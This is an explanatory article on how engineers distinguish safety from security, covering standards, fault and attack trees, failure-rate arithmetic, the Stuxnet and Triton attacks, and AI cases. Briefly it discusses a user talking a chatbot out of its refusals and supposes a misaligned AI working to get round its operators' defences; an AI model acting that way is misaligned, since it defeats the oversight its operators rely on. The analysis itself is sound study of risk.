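# The engineering distinction between safety and security applied to AI risk

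## What do engineers mean by safety and by security?

In engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk that a system will harm people, property or the environment, traditionally through faults and accidents. Security means protecting a system and its assets against deliberate attack, theft or unauthorised use. For a nuclear reactor, whether the cooling pumps will keep running through a power cut is a safety question, while whether an intruder could switch them off is a security question. The two professions have separate standards and methods, and both now work on artificial intelligence, where people often use the two words interchangeably.

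English has separate words for safety and security, but German uses *Sicherheit* for both and Spanish uses *seguridad*, as Kriaa (2016) notes in a thesis on industrial control systems. Chinese engineers write *anquan* for both, and Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, asks them to adopt a separate word for security because the shared word can mislead reviewers. Suppose a carmaker argues that its self-driving car copes with every hazard on a list, but an attacker can bypass the signature check on software updates and change how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who read only of an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the carmaker protects its updates.

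### Hazards, faults and tolerable risk

The standard vocabulary of safety comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft technical standards, usually cited as Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In a running system, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that pitches down without a command. At high altitude, the crew may have time to recover before anyone is hurt, but just after take-off they may not.

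That difference is why risk is separate from hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

Engineers also use three terms to describe how a system gets into a hazardous condition. A fault is the cause of a wrong internal state, an error is the wrong state, and a failure is the resulting departure from correct service. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a sequence of this kind. A sensor on the nose gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air (the fault), the flight computer held a wrong value (the error), and its software pushed the nose down when it should not have (the failure). Bloomfield and Rushby call the case egregious because the designers had not dealt with the likelihood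 and hazards of a single bad sensor. They add that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software departed from its safety requirements, and that the problems have been in the requirements themselves.

No useful machine has zero risk, so a definition of safety needs a threshold. ISO/IEC set it at tolerable risk, the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context, and define safety as freedom from any risk above that level. They advise standards writers to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because people often misread "safe" as protected from every hazard. When better technology makes a lower risk affordable, the tolerable level should be reviewed. To get below that level, designers should first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and people may not read the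 instructions.

### Assets, threats and vulnerabilities

Security work begins with an asset, something of value that somebody might want to steal, damage or misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, count the model, its training data and the computers it runs on among an AI system's assets. Assets need protection from an adversary, an agent that chooses its actions to defeat a defence and changes them when the defence changes. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit, and a threat is an actor or event that could exploit a weakness to damage the system or its assets. Threats have roughly the same role in security analysis as hazards have in safety analysis.

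A system can be vulnerable without being faulty. Kort and Rudina (2015) explain in *The Security for Safety Problem in Cyberphysical Systems* that the weaknesses an attacker can exploit outnumber the defects that could cause an accident on their own. An emergency maintenance password, for example, may work exactly as its designers intended. No accident analysis would list it as a defect, but an intruder could use it.

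Security specialists usually group what they protect under three properties. *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes* (Ruault, Kolski and colleagues, 2016) defines them for information systems. Confidentiality means that nobody learns information without authorisation. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes information or how the system processes it. Availability means that authorised people can always access both. Only confidentiality belongs to security alone. Engineers also studied integrity and availability as matters of accident, since a failing disk can corrupt data or make it unavailable, just as an intruder can.

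The relative importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability varies by field. Office computing puts confidentiality first, but Kriaa notes that industrial control puts availability first because a plant cannot simply stop. Kort and Rudina doubt that reordering the three properties is enough, since availability alone does not cover the physical quantities that matter. For example, a furnace controller can stay online throughout an attack that overheats the furnace.

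### Accident or malice

A common way to distinguish safety from security is by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering malicious acts. Karanikas (2018) traces a version of this distinction to Burns and colleagues, who classified events by whether someone intended the bad consequences. Lin and colleagues apply the intent criterion to AI, arguing that accidents and attacks call for different tools.

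Suppose Alice sends Bob an order to pay 250 euros over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. A simple rule is to add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum, which gives 7 for 250. If noise turns 250 into 350, Bob computes 8, which does not match Alice's 7, so he asks her to send the order again. Real networks use a better rule, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). A 32-bit CRC misses only about one in four billion randomly scrambled messages.

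Now suppose a forger, Eve, can alter messages on the line. She changes 250 to 950, adds the digits to get 14, and sends 950 with a 4 attached. Bob's check passes. It would also pass with a CRC of any length, including 32 bits, because Eve knows the rule and can apply it as well as Alice can. The figure of one in four billion applies only to noise and gives no assurance against Eve.

The remedy is a message authentication code, or MAC. The checksum S = CRC(m) depends only on the message m. The authentication code S = MAC(m, k) also depends on k, a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. Eve can still alter m, but without k she cannot compute the matching S, and guessing a 128-bit code would succeed about once in 10^38 tries. Bob's check also detects messages corrupted by noise, which is why Kriaa, citing work by Novak, lists this among the cases where a security measure can replace a safety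 measure. A checksum cannot replace a MAC, because Eve can compute the checksum of an altered message.

The keyed code protects only the integrity of each message. Eve can still read the order unless Alice encrypts it, or cut the line. She can also record a genuine order and resend it with its code, unless Alice includes something like a serial number that Bob can check.

The intent criterion marks a real difference in what a defence must withstand, but it is less useful for sorting requirements into safety and security. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a program in which a language model operates other software, that needs approval for refunds above $50. An attacker could trick the agent into breaking this rule, or the agent could break it by mistake. Whether the rule counts as a security or a safety requirement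 depends on which case one has in mind, and its wording doesn't indicate which. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agents and declined to sort their requirements this way, arguing that forcing each into one bin "obscures more than it clarifies".

### Which way the harm runs

The other criterion is the direction of the harm, regardless of motive. For Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the electrical standards body IEC, supports the safety half of this distinction. Its *safety* entry describes freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside".

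This view is attractive because it keeps attention on the people who might get hurt. Whether a piece of software is safe depends on what it controls and where. The US aviation regulator therefore certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and evaluates software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. The view also lets an analyst study a harm without first establishing anyone's motive. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to consider both harms that begin with a rogue user and those that begin with a fault inside the system, such as a model that makes things up.

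A weakness of this distinction is that the direction of harm depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Engineers often draw it around the equipment and leave out the people who run it. A bribed operator who wrecks a plant's controls is an insider, meaning someone with authorised access who can use it to do harm. If the operator counts as part of the environment, then the environment has harmed the system. But if the boundary includes the operator, the system has harmed itself, and neither direction fits.

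In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security" to expose such hidden differences. They then built a framework on two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, and named it SEMA after their initials. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

| | The system harms its environment | The environment harms the system |
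|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | A bad sensor reading makes an aircraft dive. Safety by intent, safety by direction. | Noise on the line garbles a message. Safety by intent, security by direction. |
| **Malice** | A hacker takes over a car and crashes it into a crowd. Security by intent, safety by direction. | A thief copies secret files. Security by intent, security by direction. |

The criteria give the same result for the diving aircraft and for the copied files, but different results for the garbled message and the hijacked car. The disagreement over accidents that befall a system also appears in how engineers use the words. Power-grid engineers use "security" for a grid's ability to withstand a sudden disturbance such as the loss of a line, with no attacker involved. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and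 found inconsistencies and overlaps.

The hijacked car is the more serious problem because the hacker damages the car's control system, and the car then hurts people. Kort and Rudina describe such attacks as a path from the informational environment, through the system, to the physical one. Their examples include Stuxnet, the malware that struck Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and an attack on a German steel mill. Safety controls did not prevent serious physical damage in these cases. One reason Kort and Rudina give is that engineers design such controls assuming that every violation is an accident or a string of coincidences.

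Many engineers mix the two criteria. Kriaa reserves "safety" for accidental risks that start in the system and harm its environment, and uses "security" for malicious risks. Under these definitions, the hijacked car is a security matter with safety consequences, but the garbled message fits neither category. Guide 51 uses neither criterion and defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Read literally, this definition covers injury by sabotage as much as injury by a worn bolt.

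### Four AI cases

Most arguments about which word to use for AI come down to cases like these.

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads a road sign | Safety | Safety |
| Somebody alters a sign to fool the car | Security | Security for the car, safety for the people around it |
| A user talks a chatbot out of its refusals | Security, if the user means to attack it | Security for the chatbot, safety for anyone its answer harms |
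| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security |

The car that misreads a sign is clearly a safety problem, though nothing may have broken. Zhao notes that a perception system can be dangerous merely because it does not detect things well enough. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, was written for this situation.

Altering the sign can lead to the same crash at the same junction. Lin and colleagues would classify this as a security problem, specifically an evasion attack, in which someone builds an input to make a model misclassify it. A carmaker that has tested the car on many thousands of ordinary signs knows something about how it handles dirt and bad light, but much less about how it would handle a person searching for the one pattern that works. Similarly, a checksum designed to catch accidental errors offers little protection against Eve.

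The chatbot case is harder to classify. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, such as those for malicious code, and a user finds a wording that gets round the refusal. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate manoeuvres of this kind as security breaches. But a curious user who means no harm might stumble on the same wording, and if intent is the test, that would be a safety failure. The developer sees identical text in both cases. If the direction of harm is the test, the classification depends on who is harmed, which may not be known until somebody runs the code.

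Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Stealing them is a breach of confidentiality, which both criteria classify as a security problem. The two criteria give different classifications once the thief uses the copy to hurt someone else, because that is malicious harm to the environment, which belongs in the same box of the table as the hijacked car.

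AI developers often don't separate safety from security and use "safety" for both. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that "safety" in AI is an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. It commonly includes attacks, which an aircraft engineer would leave to the security department. "Misuse" also has a different meaning in AI, where it refers to a person using a working system to do harm. In Guide 51, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted, such as a small child playing with a kettle. A safety case means much the same in both fields: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or operators intended. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives with software bugs, among the failures that involve no malice,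 but an AI that worked to get round its operators' defences would also meet the definition of an adversary.

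## Where did the distinction come from, and why did engineers start joining the two?

The definitions of safety and security fit together badly partly because separate groups of engineers wrote them for separate problems. In *Critical System Properties* (1993), a survey of how these groups built systems that must not fail, Rushby found that they still worked largely apart. Safety engineering grew out of hazard analysis, the study of how a plant or an aircraft could hurt people. Dependability engineers built computers that keep working when parts break, and security specialists mostly tried to keep information secret. The nuclear industry relied on protection systems, separate equipment that shuts a reactor down, while security specialists relied on kernels, small trusted programs that control all access to data. As far as Rushby knew, nobody who designed secure systems used hazard analysis.

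Rushby recounts a case that suggests what they were missing. Authorising the release of certain weapons required many independent secret codes, so the chance of an accidental authorisation was thought to be below 2^-429, or about one in 10^129. But every comparison the program made between codes depended on the same bit in the processor. If that bit stuck at zero, all the comparisons would succeed, whatever codes arrived. The estimate covered only the chance of matching the codes by accident on working hardware. Safety engineers routinely look for single faults that defeat a whole system, and such a search could have found this one.

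### A shared theory of faults

Dependability engineers made an early attempt to fit accidents and attacks into one theory. Their basic technique, checking a calculation by doing it more than once, is older than electronics. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended having separate people do the same calculation by different methods. The first electronic computers had unreliable parts, so their builders ran calculations on two or three copies of a circuit and compared the answers or took a majority vote. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace the field from there to 1980, when an international working group began to settle its vocabulary. Researchers presented seven position papers in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, combined them into one scheme in 1985.

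Laprie's general term was dependability, meaning a system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Rushby explains that the group wanted a different term because words such as "reliability" had acquired narrow technical meanings. In 1992, members of the group, led by Laprie, published a book that listed intentional faults, such as intrusions and malicious programs, alongside accidental ones. Engineers could then treat an attack as one more cause of failure and, as they already did with broken parts, try to prevent it, tolerate it, remove the weakness behind it or forecast its effects.

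Security specialists were also broadening their field. One of their early formal models, published by Bell and LaPadula in 1973, stops secrets from leaking to lower classification levels. It bars programs from reading data classified above their own level and from writing data to a lower one. In *Safe and Sound*, Brostoff and Sasse describe a 1977 model by Biba as the reverse of this one. It protects integrity instead of secrecy by barring programs from reading less trusted data or altering more trusted data.

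The two lines of work met in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a paper by Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr that classifies what can go wrong with a computer system. It describes each fault from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. The table applies the scheme to three faults: a stray particle from space, a programming slip and an attack on a computer's memory.

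| Viewpoint | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory | A programmer forgets to limit the length of an input | An attacker heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase: development or operation | Operation | Development | Operation |
| Boundary: internal or external | External | Internal | External |
| Cause: natural or human-made | Natural | Human-made | Human-made |
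| Dimension: hardware or software | Hardware | Software | Hardware |
| Objective: malicious or not | Does not apply | Not malicious | Malicious |
| Intent: deliberate or not | Does not apply | Not deliberate | Does not apply |
| Capability: accident or incompetence | Does not apply | Either | Does not apply |
| Persistence: permanent or transient | Transient | Permanent | Transient |

Eight two-way choices give 2^8 = 256 combinations, but most make no sense. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray involves no objective or incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues kept 31 as likely and sorted them into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults, which affect hardware, and interaction faults, which come from outside during use.

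An earlier version of the scheme had only six viewpoints, one of which separated malicious faults from all others. The 2004 version splits that viewpoint into objective, intent and capability. An operator who knowingly breaks a procedure to cope with an emergency, without realising the damage this may do, now commits a deliberate but non-malicious fault. Capability separates accidents from incompetence, which can belong to a whole organisation. The 2004 version's example of organisational incompetence is the failed replacement of the US air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion.

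The classification defines malicious faults as human-made. They include malicious logic, such as viruses and hidden trapdoors, and attempted intrusions, which count as external even when a system's own administrator makes them. The list of possible intruders includes "other systems", with malicious software as an example, but there is no category for a malicious fault without a human behind it. The classification's authors came closest to considering a machine with aims of its own when they mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in a remark about future surprises.

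With this vocabulary, an engineer can describe an attack and an accident as the same kind of chain. An outside fault usually does harm only if there is already a fault inside, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. They compare an intrusion to radiation that gets in where a device lacks shielding. Even Kort and Rudina's emergency maintenance password can count as a fault, one that designers introduced deliberately for convenience.

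Unlike radiation, though, an attacker adapts to defences. The classification records that an attacker means harm but not how the attacker will respond. The paper also lists common measures of dependability and security as still to be found.

### Harm done and harm enabled

In the same year as Laprie's book, Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson defined safety and security by how a failure leads to harm. A system is safety-critical if its failure could harm us directly, and security-critical if its failure could enable or help somebody else to harm us. For example, a leaked timetable of a guard's patrols does harm only if somebody, such as a burglar, uses it.

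They also distinguished absolute harm, such as death or injury, from relative harm, which is a loss of position compared with someone else. A firm suffers relative harm when a competitor gets its plans. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of the field, quotes their definition of a security-critical service as one whose behaviour could be "sufficient to cause relative harm, but never sufficient to cause absolute harm".

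These definitions avoid having to establish motive, since the leaked timetable is equally useful to the burglar whether a thief or a software bug released it. The word "never" is harder to defend because it excludes any system that could kill people from the security-critical class, however attractive that system is to an attacker. This exclusion probably seemed more natural in 1992, when far fewer dangerous machines were networked.

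### Separate standards for faults and attacks

International standards led the two groups to use different paperwork, staff and evidence. The main families of standards divide the work as follows, based on Zhao's account of their scope.

| Standard | What it applies to | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and electronic safety systems in general | Faults |
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Faults |
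| ISO 21448 | Driver assistance and automated driving | Limits of a system that has no fault, or foreseeable misuse |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Attacks |

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. For a car that brakes automatically, engineers use ISO 26262 to analyze what happens if the brake controller fails. They use ISO 21448 to analyze whether a controller with no faults might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, and ISO/SAE 21434 to analyze whether somebody could send the brakes a false command. The accident may be the same in each case, but the analyses start from different causes and produce different documents.

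In both industrial automation and car making, international security standards came about a decade after safety standards. In automation, the first parts of the safety standard IEC 61508 appeared in 1998 and the first part of the security standard IEC 62443 in 2009. For cars, the safety standard ISO 26262 dates from 2011 and the security standard ISO/SAE 21434 from 2021. A company could therefore have spent years building a safety department before it had an international standard for the corresponding security work.

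The separation was never complete. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) point out that safety standards already required engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorized actions" when they analysed hazards. The standards lacked an explicit framework for doing so. National regulation can reinforce the divide, and Menon and Vidalis describe very different regulatory regimes for safety and cyber security in the United Kingdom. BSI, the British standards body, reports that experts in both fields want ways to connect their work without changing existing practices, which may be difficult.

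### Attacks on safety equipment

Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, note that until the end of the Cold War "security" mainly meant defending the state against foreign threats. Civilian industry therefore had some reason to leave attackers to the government. From then until 11 September 2001, regulators and managers of hazardous plants still paid much less attention to attacks than to accidents. Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, names the 11 September attacks and Stuxnet as the events that changed safety engineering, which had traditionally excluded malevolent behaviour.

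Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, was discovered in 2010. According to public analyses, it could spread on USB sticks to computers with no internet connection. On each Windows computer it infected, it searched for the Siemens software used to program industrial controllers, and it did damage only where the equipment matched its target. There it changed the controllers' programs so that the centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, ran too fast and later too slowly, while the operators saw recorded readings from normal operation.

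Another version attacked safety equipment directly. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, found that it took over the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves. The protective program kept running but did not respond, because it received only the replayed readings.

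The Triton attack of 2017 targeted the last automatic defence of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a plant has one set of controllers to run the process and a separate set to shut it down if, for example, the pressure climbs too high. By public accounts, the intruders moved through the company's network to the computer that engineers used to program the shutdown controllers. These controllers have a physical key that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change their software, and staff had left it there. The intruders used malware, later named Triton, to load their own code into the controllers.

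The attack failed because of a mechanism built to guard against accidents. Each controller contains redundant processors that check one another, much as early computer builders compared copies of a circuit. In August 2017 a check failed, and the controllers shut the plant down as designed. Investigators then found the malware, and the security company FireEye described it publicly in December. A controller had already caused a shutdown in June, but engineers had attributed it to an equipment fault.

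Nobody was hurt, but the plant was lucky. Redundant processors catch a fault that affects one of them. If the intruders had loaded working code into all of them, their outputs would have matched and the check would have passed. The plant could then have run normally, with no automatic shutdown in an emergency. By Burns, McDermid and Dobson's causal test, the disabled controller resembles the leaked patrol timetable because it hurts nobody until pressure rises dangerously, which an attacker might also be able to cause.

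### If it's not secure, it's not safe

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argued four years before Triton that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores attackers. They called their approach security-informed safety, with the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Engineers had often assumed that attackers could not reach safety systems because the systems used specialised hardware or had an "air gap" separating them from other networks. Bloomfield and colleagues replied that the air gap often does not exist and that modern safety systems use ordinary hardware, software and network equipment.

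They worked through an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body. The hazard, a wrong dose, stays the same when attackers enter the picture. What changes is the judgement of how likely the hazard is to cause an accident, and with it several supporting claims:

- **The delivered pump matches the one that evaluators tested.** This claim must now hold even if somebody tampers with pumps on the way to the hospital.
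- **The testing tools are trustworthy.** A compromised tool could insert malicious code or deliberately leave a defect out of its report.
- **The pump will remain safe.** Attackers improve, so a hospital may have to replace a pump whose parts are all in good order.
- **Design details stay confidential.** A conventional safety case has little reason to mention secrecy, but leaked details could help somebody plan an attack.

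Menon and Vidalis add that an intruder could disable a backup system, or break the separation between software that matters for safety and other software. Either would undermine an argument that assumed the parts were independent.

Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. An insecure pump that leaks patients' names is still safe in the ordinary sense if it always gives the right dose. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this, since they sort issues into security alone, safety alone and both. Their examples support the narrower claim that a security weakness can invalidate a safety argument. That is reason enough to bring security specialists into the work, and engineers have since developed methods for analysing accidents and attacks together.

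Some security researchers had been borrowing from safety for longer. Brostoff and Sasse observed that security experts blamed users, calling them the "weakest link", much as accident investigators had once blamed pilots. Safety researchers had learned to look at confusing instruments and impossible tasks instead. Brostoff and Sasse wanted to treat passwords the same way, because people with too many to remember share them or choose easy ones.

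They also argued that, from the victim's point of view, accident and malice differ less than people think. A pedestrian should cross the road when no cars are coming, whether the danger is a careless driver or an assassin in a car. This advice addresses a vulnerability common to both dangers, but it works less well against a persistent assassin, who can wait round the corner until the pedestrian steps out.

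### One word or two

Joining the fields raises a practical problem in languages that use one word for both safety and security. Besides German and Spanish, Spiekermann lists Portuguese (*segurança*) and Swedish (*säkerhet*). French engineers have sometimes added a second noun to be clear. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010), a paper on critical systems, uses *sécurité innocuité*, roughly "security in the sense of harmlessness", for safety.

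Zhao proposes that Chinese keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already appears in diplomacy, such as in the name of a Chinese-Peruvian arrangement for protecting people and companies. Zhao rejects *anfang* because it suggests cameras and burglar alarms. Laws and standards would keep their official names, while new papers, textbooks and engineering documents would adopt the new term and give the English word beside it at first use.

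Zhao considers three objections and regards the first, that established usage cannot change, as the strongest. *Anquan* is already in the titles of China's cybersecurity and data security laws and in many national standards. Zhao replies that this makes the change more urgent, because an ambiguous word in a form or a database keeps causing confusion after any single conversation ends. Nobody has to rename everything at once, and if *anbao* doesn't help, people will stop using it.

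The reply shows that trying a new word would take little effort, but it is less clear how much the word would achieve. English already has separate words for safety and security, yet English-speaking engineers still built safety systems on the assumption that nobody would attack them. Clements and StJohn-Green warn in *Safety Versus Security* that the difference can get lost even in the nuclear industry, where "safety first" is the rule.

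Another objection is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" did not either.

The last objection is that safety and security are so intertwined that separating the words is pointless. Zhao replies that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each. Engineers who want to study how security affects safety likewise need separate words for them. Chinese currently uses *anquan* for both, so "security-informed safety" is translated as "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

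## How does each discipline estimate risk?

Safety engineers and security specialists draw similar diagrams of how a system could go wrong. Safety engineers mostly use them to estimate how often an accident will happen, while security specialists use them to work out what a capable opponent could do, because an opponent who finds a way in can use it again and again.

### Fault trees and failure rates

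Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023). A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down to the component failures that could cause it. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen.

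For example, a chemical tank with an automatic shutdown valve bursts if the pressure surges and the valve fails to close, so the fault tree has an AND gate below "tank bursts". Engineers rate the valve by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. The valve stays open nearly all the time, so nobody may notice that it has jammed until a test or an emergency.

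Suppose valves of this type jam about once in a million hours and staff test this one every year. If it jams at a random moment between tests, it stays jammed for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. The chance of finding it jammed in an emergency is therefore about 4,380 in a million, or 0.0044. The probability is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected until a test and T is the time between tests. The fuller formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also account for repair time and failures that the equipment detects by itself.

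A second valve on the same pipe helps because either one can stop the flow. If the two jammed independently, the chance of finding both jammed would be about λ²T²/3, or 0.000026. But the same corrosive liquid or careless technician can disable both, so engineers assign a fraction of failures, β, to shared causes. If β is 10%, the chance rises to about 0.00046, which is about 18 times higher. Shared causes account for nearly all of that 0.00046.

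IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
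| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the per-demand figures are for equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, such as the shutdown valve. The hourly figures are for equipment in frequent or continuous use, such as a car's steering.

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from tolerable risk. If the pressure surges once in ten years and society tolerates a burst tank once in 20,000 years, the shutdown may fail in at most one surge in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band. The single valve, at 0.0044, reaches only SIL 2. The pair just meets the target at 0.00046, although the standard also sets requirements for the equipment's design, development and maintenance. An alarm and a human operator would not be enough, because HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly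 one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

### Random and systematic failures

The calculation works for valves because they fail from wear and corrosion more or less at random, and records from many similar valves show a fairly steady failure rate. Brazendale (1995) contrasts these random hardware faults with systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification or design that make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs. Replacing a worn valve fixes the problem, but a new copy of a badly designed valve has the same defect. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, quotes the car standard ISO 26262, under which the cause of a systematic failure can be eliminated only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar.

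All software failures are systematic in this sense. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that programs do not wear out or break, and that their faults are there from the start. Software still has a kind of failure probability, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program gives wrong answers for one input in a thousand, weighted by how often each input occurs, its probability of failure is 0.001 per input. But this probability depends on where the program runs. A heating controller that crashes at temperatures below zero might run for decades in Singapore but fail in its first winter in Oslo.

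Redundancy also works less well for software, since two copies of a program fail on the same input. Engineers can instead have separate teams write different programs for the same job. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that in experiments this method improved reliability much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail too.

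Standards therefore treat software differently from valves. IEC 61508 assigns software a SIL and recommends development methods for each level, but it does not require anyone to demonstrate the matching failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call this an apparent oddity. If a shutdown function may fail only once in 2,000 demands, the software inside it must be at least that reliable. They know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated such reliability to an assessor.

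In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) asks operators to show that they produced the software to a high standard and that an independent team then searched it for faults. However good this evidence is, inspectors should generally accept no claimed failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for a single computer-based safety system. Without a strong justification, the limit is about 0.3, or almost one failure in every three demands. ONR also counts cyber-attack as a type of systematic failure, which makes some sense because an attack that works once will usually work again until somebody changes the system.

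### How much testing would be enough?

Testing could in principle supply the missing failure rate. Suppose a program fails with probability p on each trial. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p needs enough trials that a program as bad as p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

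n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 10^-4, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the tester needs about 46,000. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want safety arguments to include separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment.

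Running 30,000 trials of a reactor's shutdown system is feasible. The system may go years without facing a real emergency, but testers can simulate one every minute and finish in three weeks. ONR highly recommends such statistical testing. If the program fails on trial 20,000, however, repairing it may introduce a new fault. The earlier successes then provide little evidence about the repaired program, so the testers can't just run the remaining 10,000 trials.

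Continuous control systems would need far longer testing. Civil airliners are required to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement excluded software faults. They argue that the figure is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

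Even 10,000 copies running at once would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. They took data on six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue until each program had a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that level would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, but the rest can take a very long time to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

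Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone much more confident needs other evidence. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can be strong evidence, but the specification may be wrong about what the program has to do or about the world around it.

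The 3/p rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the trials must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in service. The probability of failure must stay constant, and testers must notice every failure. In one assessment, developers gave assurances that their software did not depend on GPS, the satellite navigation system. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of records from places with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence.

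Another of their examples is critical software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, and then stops doing its normal job. The developers' records of normal operation would probably leave this mode out, so a customer could see a perfect history and install the software where that combination occasionally occurs by chance. The software would then fail occasionally, but an insider who knew the combination could make it fail almost all the time.

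### Attack trees and severity scores

Security specialists use attack trees, which have the same AND and OR gates as fault trees but an attacker's goal at the top. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants somebody's PIN. The attacker can steal the notebook that contains it or mount a cryptographic attack, so the tree has an OR gate at the top. The cryptographic attack works only if the attacker intercepts transactions and the encryption is weak, so that branch has an AND gate.

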